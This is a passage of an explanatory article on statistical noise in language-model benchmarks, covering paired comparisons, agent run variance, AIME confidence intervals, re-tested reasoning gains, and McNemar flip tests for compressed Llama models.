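| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 | 8 |
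| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Each score has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the unpaired standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5.5 points, and the threshold for a significant difference is 11. Pairing removes most of the question noise, and averaging removes most of the answer noise. Neither method alone lowers the threshold below 8 points, but using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Meta's Llama 3 report gives unpaired intervals of about 7 points either side of each HumanEval score. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons fall short of this.

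Temperature also affects how much of the noise comes from questions and how much from answers. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding short programs, answer noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller's true/false example led to the same result in theory.

When each item has only a few answers, its average score still contains some answer noise, and a tester who doesn't subtract that noise will mistake it for question noise. On MATH500 with five answers per problem, Wang found that skipping this correction made the estimate of paired question noise wrong by about 70%, and adding more problems did not help.

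### Why a steady lead in training can mislead

Developers often judge a change to their training method by a training curve, which plots the test score as training proceeds. In Wang's example, two training runs, A and B, start from the same checkpoint, and B scores higher than A on SWE-bench Verified each time they are tested during training.

When Wang redrew the 500 tasks at random without pairing, A came out ahead in many redraws, so the lead could have been noise by this analysis. With pairing, the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) was 1.7 (p ≈ 0.09). Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, and the z-score rose to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005). If all the noise had come from independent answers, averaging five of them would have multiplied the z-score by √5, giving 3.8. The actual increase was close to that, which is consistent with question noise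 being a small part of the total here. However, the averaged results compare two stretches of training rather than two particular checkpoints that a company could release.

The curve alone could not have justified this conclusion, because all its points come from the same 500 tasks and so cannot measure question noise. Wang illustrates the problem with 100 true/false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model always repeats its own answers, B leads by 2 points in every run and the curve is steady. But each score has a standard error of 5 points, so a different set of 100 questions could easily put A ahead.

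Some leaderboards also publish error bars that leave out question noise. The Princeton leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, for example, shows the lowest and highest score across an agent's runs and calls this range a confidence interval. With few runs, the range also understates answer noise. With two runs, it contains the agent's long-run average on those tasks only about half the time, since both runs may easily fall on the same side of that average. Wang makes a similar criticism of the intervals published for Terminal-Bench, which reflect only the variation between runs.

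The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate even of answer noise. Results on individual items are far more informative, because an item that a model passes in three of five runs directly shows how much the model's answers vary. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 items, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

Training also involves chance. Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used to train them. On the question-answering test Natural Questions, these pairs differed significantly more often than sampling noise would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they did so less often. A significant difference between two versions can therefore be real without being due to the developer's change.

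### Repeated runs of coding agents

Small differences between runs have more time to grow when a model works as an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues examined one case in which two runs of the same agent on the same task were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. They found that runs generally diverged within the first 1% of their length.

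To measure the effect on scores, they ran three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and at two temperature settings. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 attempts at tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

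These figures agree reasonably well with Wang's model, in which each of the two agents contributes half of the variance p(1 − p)/N. For an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, the model gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 for DeepSWE-preview at that accuracy. Across the twelve configurations, the model gives 1.2 to 1.5 points. The measured range is wider, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

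With the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These counts are for detecting an improvement on the same 500 tasks. The improvement may not appear on other tasks, particularly when the two agents use unrelated models and tend to fail on different kinds of tasks.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report the intraclass correlation, the measure Lamberti used, alongside an agent's score. A high value suggests that repeated runs add little precision to that score, but they can still help in a comparison of versions. The figures on Wang's website imply a correlation of about 0.67 for a single score on SWE-bench Verified, but only about 0.01 for the paired difference between two checkpoints, where repeats help a great deal.

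*EvoWeb* (2026) reports how much newer models' grades varied over three runs on 32 web applications. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's and Opus's grades differed by 0.001, which is far too little to rank them. Three runs give only coarse estimates of these standard deviations, which also don't include the variation from the choice of applications.

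A company that uses an agent for one job faces the extreme case, a test with a single item. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each combination of three agents and two models 52 times. Among runs that obeyed the task's rules about data, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. A comparison based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

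They then replaced one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3. The average score rose by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, which leaves little doubt about the improvement on this task. If each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time. All of these scores came from flights in 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the gain over the starting program remained, which more runs scored on the 2006 flights could not have revealed.

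### Memory limits, time limits and the clock

Anthropic's engineers discovered the 6-point hardware effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when they noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

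The engineers then tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut the rate of environment errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the tasks that had hit these errors would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut environment errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4. The extra resources let the model use methods it could not use before. On one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

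The limit can therefore affect one version more than another. If a new version installs large packages more often than the old one, it could score worse under tight limits and better under generous ones.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which is still close to the size of many reported improvements. Time limits can have a similar effect, because an agent on a slow server gets less done in the time allowed. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic affects response times, but they did not measure this. They suggest running public coding tests at different times and on different days, and treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with skepticism until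 the setups are known to match. They advise test makers to set a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cutoff, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within the noise.

When a score depends on how fast a program runs, timing the program adds noise even after the agent has finished. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, re-scored the same finished submissions without calling the model again. It estimates that this measurement noise accounts for about a third of the variance between independent runs, though with only three runs the share is very uncertain. Ten submissions also changed between correct and incorrect. Seven produced numbers that were within the allowed tolerance one time and outside it the other, and three failed to run once. The standard deviation between full runs was 2.5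 to 4.4 points, so a lead of a few points in a single run does not establish which agent is better.

### What the measurements leave out

All of Wang's data come from answers marked right or wrong, so the rule of thumb may not hold for partial credit, style ratings or counts of unwanted behavior.

Wang also did not correct for clusters, although the website notes that SWE-bench may need it. According to Epoch AI, the 500 tasks come from only 12 programs. The correction would matter most after averaging several answers per task, since clustering inflates the question noise but not the noise from separate answers. If clustering tripled the paired question noise between two checkpoints, about the factor that Miller found for single scores on the reading test DROP, the total paired error with one answer per task would rise only from 1.9 points to 2.0. With ten answers per task, it would rise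 from 0.6 to 0.9, making a 1-point change harder to detect.

Averaging over many answers also measures something different from a single run. Wang imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly. Averaging enough answers per question makes the 1-point difference statistically significant. With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so it can't be detected. If each model instead answers many times and submits its most frequent answer, both score 100%. The averages of 60% and 61% are the right numbers for someone who asks once, but the difference is too small for that person to notice.

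An average also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. In one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while a second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first can solve every problem with enough attempts, while the second stays at 50%.

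### Do very hard tasks excuse very small tests?

Tests for agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. A common defense of such small tests is that a model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not the solution to a hard task such as writing a working program of a thousand lines. Wang accepts this argument for extreme cases, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

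Wang objects that problems this hard are almost useless as a regular test. Models are expected to fail them, and when both versions fail, the tester learns nothing about which is better. Once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, the tasks are no longer so special, and the ordinary statistics apply again.

Suppose an old version solves 4 of 80 very hard tasks and a new version solves 8 others, none by guessing. If the two versions were equally good, each success would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur about 39% of the time. Even if the new version solved the same 4 tasks as the old one plus 4 more, the p-value would be 0.125. A success proves that a version can solve the task, but not that the other version would have failed on a second attempt.

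Job interviewers and mathematics examiners learn a lot from a few hard problems. Wang points out that they look at how the candidate reached the answer and whether it seems memorized, whereas a typical model test reduces hours of an agent's work to a single pass or fail. Wang argues that if tests keep getting smaller and harder, they will have to provide more information per task.

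## AIME and other very small tests: which reported gains survive

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two 15-question papers a year, and developers often use all 30 questions to test mathematical reasoning. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a reported gain of 3 points can depend on one answer. With so few questions, the noise is large and the usual error bars can be wrong.

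### Error bars for 30 questions

If a new version answers all 30 questions correctly, the usual formula for right-or-wrong items gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a version with a true success rate of 95% would get all 30 right about a fifth of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals in real results, including those for the 15-question AIME II 2025. Other intervals extended above 100%, which happens on a 30-question test whenever a model gets 27, 28 or 29 questions right.

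The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids both faults. It contains every true rate that a statistical test would not reject. A version with true rate p scores 30 out of 30 with probability p³⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 88.4%, so the interval for that score runs from 88.4% to 100%.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that also works on short tests:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed score, n is the number of questions and z = 1.96

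The extra terms move the middle of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. A Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. The table gives all four intervals, in percent.

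| Right answers out of 30 | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 to 68 | 33 to 67 | 31 to 69 | 33 to 67 |
| 29 | 90 to 103 | 83 to 99 | 83 to 100 | 83 to 99 |
| 30 | 100 to 100 | 89 to 100 | 88 to 100 | 89 to 100 |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to measure how often each method's intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each rate and test length. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3.

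Most of this shortfall comes from perfect scores and zeros. If every true rate is equally likely, then every number of right answers from 0 to 30 is also equally likely. Two of those 31 results, or 6.5%, produce an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. Bootstrapping has the same weakness, because resampling from 30 right answers always gives 30 right answers.

Even on short tests, the Wilson and Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The exact interval contains it at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the other two. Their simulation favors the Bayesian interval because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they used true rates concentrated near the top or bottom of the scale, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the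 usual interval.

Wang treats the bell curve as adequate for tests with more than 100 items. The two positions differ little for single scores, because nearly all of the shortfall at 100 items comes from scores at or near 0% and 100%.

### Comparing two versions on a very short test

The paired formula can also mislead on a very short test. If a new version correctly answers every AIME question the old one did, plus four more, its 13-point gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero under the formula, which counts as significant. But the exact p-value is 0.125, as in the earlier example of four extra hard tasks. If the new version still missed none of the questions the old one got right, it would need six more correct answers, a gain of 20 points, for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05.

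The same problem can affect a test of 100 items when scores are high. By Wang's rule of thumb, two versions that each score 95% disagree on only about five items. If all five favor the new version, the exact p-value is 0.06, while the bell-curve approximation gives about 0.02.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, mostly with positively correlated results, as expected for two language models. On short tests, every method except the Bayesian ones gave intervals that missed the true difference too often. A simple Bayesian method needs only the two totals. If the old version gets 20 questions right and the new one 24, the tester draws thousands of plausible true rates for each from its beta distribution and subtracts them in pairs. The new version has the higher rate in about 87% of the draws, and the middle 95% of the differences run from roughly −9 to +34 percentage points.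 A more elaborate method also uses the correlation between the two sets of answers, which narrows the interval.

For clustered items, the simulation gave each cluster its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. With few questions, even Miller's clustered standard error produced intervals that were too narrow. The method that worked draws many guesses at the overall rate and at how much the clusters differ. It then weights each guess by how probable the observed number of right answers in each cluster would be if that guess were correct. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted guesses at the overall rate.

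### How far AIME scores move

Answer noise alone can move a model's score on the same 30 questions by several points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small open models available in early 2025, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the seed for the random draws.

They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 fixed questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results for AIME 2024, which use ten runs per model, the largest standard deviation is 8.9 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the solutions of a much larger one, has an average score of 28.7% with a standard deviation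 of 4.8 points.

Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score on the study's three mathematics tests by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a related setting that restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. Scores fell when the researchers cut off long answers or left out the prompt format that a model had learned in training.

The same model's score varied across five computer clusters, by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Chance may explain a good part of this. If each cluster's score was the average of ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points.

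Averaging more answers per question reduces this noise at a predictable rate. Wang's model of answer noise implies a standard deviation of about 5.8 points for a single run at 28% accuracy, and so 2.0 points for an average of eight runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports the same 2.0 points across 16 averages of eight answers per question, for a model that scored 27.7% on AIME 2024. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 answers per question and found 0.7 to 1.2 points, where the model predicts about 1.1. That paper treats differences of a point or less as noise, which is too low a threshold, because when each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference has to reach nearly 3 points to be significant.

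Newer models' scores also vary between repeated evaluations. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of each model, each with eight answers per question. Qwen3-1.7B scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024, and OLMo-3-7B-Think scored between 70.0% and 72.1% on AIME 2026.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as short as AIME. At an accuracy near 30%, ten runs of each version on the same 30 questions give a minimum detectable difference of about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point change would take nearly 60 runs of each.

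### Which gains held up in 2025

Many research groups had tried to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the resulting models on the same software and type of hardware. They ran each model ten times on each AIME, using the best settings they found for that model. The table shows the change from the starting model, in points, for seven models trained to be more accurate. Two others, trained mainly to give shorter answers, did not beat the starting model on AIME 2024.

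| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but these disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement only for DeepScaleR. They point out that most of the improved scores lie within the range of scores from single runs of the starting model. This is a fair objection to a claim based on one run, but it is too strict for averages of ten runs, which have less than a third of the error of a single run.

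The differences in the table have standard errors of between 2 and 3 points. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, although Hochlehnert and colleagues count it as not significant. Its gain on AIME 2025 is well within the noise. FastCuRL's gains are more than two standard errors from zero in both years. These standard errors cover only answer noise, so they support an improvement only on these particular questions. The AIME 2025 results are a better guide to whether the improvement extends to other questions.

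Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting, meaning that training or tuning had improved performance on the familiar questions but not the underlying skill. The evidence is weak for STILL-3 because its gains on the two tests do not differ significantly. It is stronger for LIMR, a model built by reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025.

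Larger gains survived. OpenThinker, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model, and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3%. Reinforcement learning on models without previous instruction training also produced clear gains on longer tests such as MATH500, where Oat-Zero-7B rose from 64.3% to 79.4%.

Even a gain that survives repeated testing may not be due to the method its developers credit. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of later work on training reasoning models, notes that random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo. It also notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

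Luck in training is another possible cause. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models trained on their own answers, ran each method with three seeds. Training on the model's majority answers changed accuracy by +4.0 points with one seed, −2.8 with another and −1.0 with the third. A developer who had tried only the first seed would have reported an improvement.

### How often published differences are noise

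Nobody has counted how many reported gains survive across the whole field. The available counts cover different kinds of comparison, and most are based on whether the test was large enough to support the claim, so a difference that fails this check may still be real.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then a standard way to compare models. They gathered 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which gave no significance test. They used the size of each gain and the likely agreement between the models to estimate that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant. Only 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power to detect the expected improvement.

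The smallest GLUE tests were the least suitable for comparing models. On WNLI, which has 147 items, the average claimed gain was 1.7 points, below the minimum detectable difference of about 5.3.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applies a stricter standard to two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, Kotawala uses the sample-size formula to calculate how many items would give 80% power if the true difference equaled the observed one.

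The resolution ratio q is the actual number of items divided by this required number. A pair is resolved if q is at least 1, which requires the observed difference to be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero. Significance requires only 1.96, so a difference can be significant but unresolved. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 items, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 by the usual approximation and 0.054 by an exact test. For this pair, q is about one half.

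Kotawala compared every pair among five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on each of four tests. Of these 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with differences of up to 2 points and four of the ten with differences between 2 and 5 points. The 23 larger differences were all resolved.

On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. The number rose to six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. The change was largest for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which are 6.6 points apart. Clustering raises the number of items needed to resolve them from 432 to 13,621, because the lead comes mainly from certain subjects. This correction is appropriate if the subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but not if the reader cares only about these 14.

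Answers are harder to compare when a test has no fixed key. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audits 157 claimed improvements on tests scored by AI judges. Sixty of the gains could be converted to a common scale from 0 to 5, and their median was 0.28. With 30 test items, every benchmark examined had a measurement error larger than that. Published tests usually have more items, so the share of gains smaller than the measurement error is uncertain. Fewer than 20% of the audited papers stated whether the evaluation had been repeated.

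| Source | Comparisons counted | Definition | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Claimed improvements on GLUE in 14 papers | Estimated to be not significant | About 49% |
| Kotawala | All 40 pairs of five models on four tests | Too few items for 80% power | 28% |
| Kotawala | Nine pairs of neighbors on MMLU-Pro | Too few items for 80% power | 44%, or 67% with clusters |
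| *evalci* | Neighbors in one public ranking | Not significant after correction for the number of comparisons | One third |
| *Ask Which, Not How Good* | 60 gains scored by AI judges | Below the measurement error of a 30-item test | More than half |

These shares depend heavily on which models are compared. Models next to each other in a ranking have similar scores by construction, while Kotawala's 40 pairs include differences of more than 15 points. Claimed improvements are also a selected group, because researchers are less likely to publish a method that appeared to do nothing.

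Missing data make better counts difficult. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about models reduced in size, found only 16 eligible sources. None of them reported how often the original and compressed models disagreed on individual items, so the audit had to estimate this from other data. The paper states that it does not give a share for the field.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

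A small test can detect a small improvement only when luck makes that improvement look much bigger. Card and colleagues give an example in which a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one. Only the new model is right on 6% of items, and only the old one is right on 4%. With 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the new model's observed lead must exceed about 2.8 points to be significant, which already overstates the true 2 points. The test's power is about 25%, and the significant differences average nearly 4 points, or 1.9 times the true difference. With 2,000 items, the power rises to almost 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

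The effect is far worse on AIME. Suppose two versions score around 30%, the new one is truly 3 points better, and each answers every question once. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is 8.4 points, so a difference must be about 16 points to be significant. Under the bell-curve approximation, that happens only 6.5% of the time. The significant differences average about 20 points in size, nearly seven times the true value, and one in six favors the old version.

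*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a similar calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. They found that significant results from a study with 6% power exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

The best of several results tends to overstate a model's true performance, even when no significance test was used to select it. If a developer runs ten equally good models on AIME once each, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, the highest score will be about 9 points above their true level on average. Scoring the chosen model on a fresh set of runs removes this bias, provided the developer reports the new score whatever it is.

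An exaggerated result also leads to a follow-up test that is too small. By the sample-size formula, a tester who plans for a gain of 3.8 points when the true gain is 2 points will use less than a third of the items needed. The follow-up will then probably find no significant difference, even though the new version is better.

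## Compressed and upgraded Llama models: counting the answers that flip

AIME is so short that only large changes stand out from its noise. But companies that compress a model to make it cheaper to run want to detect a loss of even a fraction of a point. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, with compressed copies. Each copy answered the same 25,282 items from six tests, including MATH, MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA.

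Compression here means storing numbers with fewer bits. The original works with 16-bit numbers. In one copy, Kübler and colleagues left the weights alone and reduced only the attention cache, which holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, and the calculations that use it. These went from 16 bits to 8. The results fall into four groups:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
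|---|---|---|
| Copy right | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| Copy wrong | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The original got 10,728 items right (42.43%) and the copy 10,529 (41.65%). The copy got 1,241 items wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong, a net loss of 199 items, or 0.79 percentage points. These 2,283 items are the flips. The other 22,999 items, on which the two models agree, don't affect the difference.

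Items that do not flip have no effect on the strength of the evidence. Deleting them would raise the difference to 8.7 points but increase its standard error by the same factor. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They had the original model answer MMLU-Pro ten times at a low temperature, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 items. The remaining items, little more than half of the benchmark, still contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit cache caused.

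### A coin toss for every flip

If the copy is exactly as accurate as the original, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. In 2,283 tosses, the expected number of heads is about 1,142, with a standard deviation of 24. The observed number, 1,241, is more than four standard deviations above that, and the probability of getting at least that many is 0.000017.

This is the exact one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. With b items lost and c gained, the p-value is

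p = Σ C(b + c, k)/2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in b + c tosses. McNemar's original test uses the approximation (b − c)²/(b + c) and counts differences in both directions. The exact p-value of 0.125 for four extra AIME answers came from a two-sided version of the coin-toss test. A one-sided test halves the p-value of a loss, which is legitimate only if the tester decided beforehand to look for losses alone.

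The flip rate f also determines the test's power. If the two models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is √(f/N), where N is the number of items. For a true loss of δ, the approximate power is

power = Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, and 1.645 is the one-sided threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. For 80% power, δ must be 2.49 standard errors. With 25,282 items and a flip rate of 9%, the minimum detectable loss is 0.47 points. A higher flip rate makes the same net loss harder to detect, because the extra flips in both directions add noise.

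Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend making this calculation before any test of a compressed model, using the two-sided version with 2.80 in place of 2.49. Their own trial compared four models with their 4-bit copies on 500 items from each of four tests, and the largest change was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points if 10% of items flip and 2.8 points if 5% flip. Zhuang and colleagues had not kept the results for individual items, so they could not tell which figure applied.

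Wang's rule of thumb, √(p(1 − p)/N), overstates the noise when comparing models this similar. For the 8-bit cache, it gives a standard error of 0.31 points, while counting the flips gives 0.19. The rule implies that two models with 42% accuracy disagree on 24% of items, but these two disagree on only 9%. Wang's derivation assumes that chance affects each model's answers independently, whereas at temperature 0 a compressed copy usually gives the same answer as the original. When the original model is run again, the rule overstates the standard error more than fourfold.

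### Flips in an unchanged model

Kübler and colleagues also tested the uncompressed model against itself at temperature 0. Running the same command again flipped 331 items, or 1.3%. Of these, 328 were in MATH, where the model writes out its solutions, and three were in IFEval, a test of following instructions. None of the 19,741 items in the other four tests flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of items. Accuracy did not fall in any of these four checks.

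As in Thinking Machines' experiment with repeated answers at temperature 0, the cause is rounding, which makes the result depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 also gives 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

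In another example from Yuan and colleagues, rounding changed the wording of an answer. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. On another, both were at about 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across these combinations was 9.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, and 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives shorter answers. A standard deviation of 9.2 points is about the largest possible if each of the test's 30 answers were independently right or wrong at random. With 32-bit arithmetic, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation was zero.

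### Which compressed copies got worse

The table shows the main results. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, Kübler and colleagues left out MATH because the software failed to read the model's answers properly, which left 20,282 items. Activations are the intermediate results of the model's calculations. The p-values are calculated from the total number of flips across all the tests.

| Model and change | Flip rate | Items lost | Items gained | Change in points | p-value |
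|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, different processor type | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 4.5% | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
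| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 4.2% | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.2% | 485 | 362 | −0.61 | 0.00001 |

The loss from the 8B model's 8-bit cache would be easy to miss in the separate test scores. The copy scored lower on the three largest tests, the same on GPQA and IFEval, and half a point higher on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 items.

The flip rate does not show whether a copy got worse. The FP8 copy and the 8-bit cache both flipped about 9% of items, but the FP8 copy's flips were almost evenly balanced. Kübler and colleagues therefore reject an earlier proposal to treat a 5% flip rate as a sign of damage. A flip rate well above that of a rerun still shows that the copy behaves differently, which may matter to users who depend on particular answers.

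### Three ways to combine six tests

Kübler and colleagues combine the results from the separate tests in three ways.

The pooled test adds up all the lost and gained items and does one coin-toss calculation on the totals. It is the most powerful of the three when the damage is spread evenly, but it can miss a loss on one small test when thousands of other items are unaffected.

The max-drop test checks for damage on a single benchmark. For each benchmark it calculates (b − c)/√(b + c), the number of standard errors by which losses exceed gains, and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as big as the observed one. This accounts for picking the worst of six results.

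Fisher's method combines the p-values from each test by calculating −2 Σ ln pᵢ. If nothing has changed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test. Several moderately small p-values can add up to strong evidence. In simulations, this method's power was between that of the other two methods.

Kübler and colleagues call a loss significant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. Each test has a false alarm rate of 5%, so the combined rate can be as high as 15%. It is usually lower, because the three tests use the same data and often agree.

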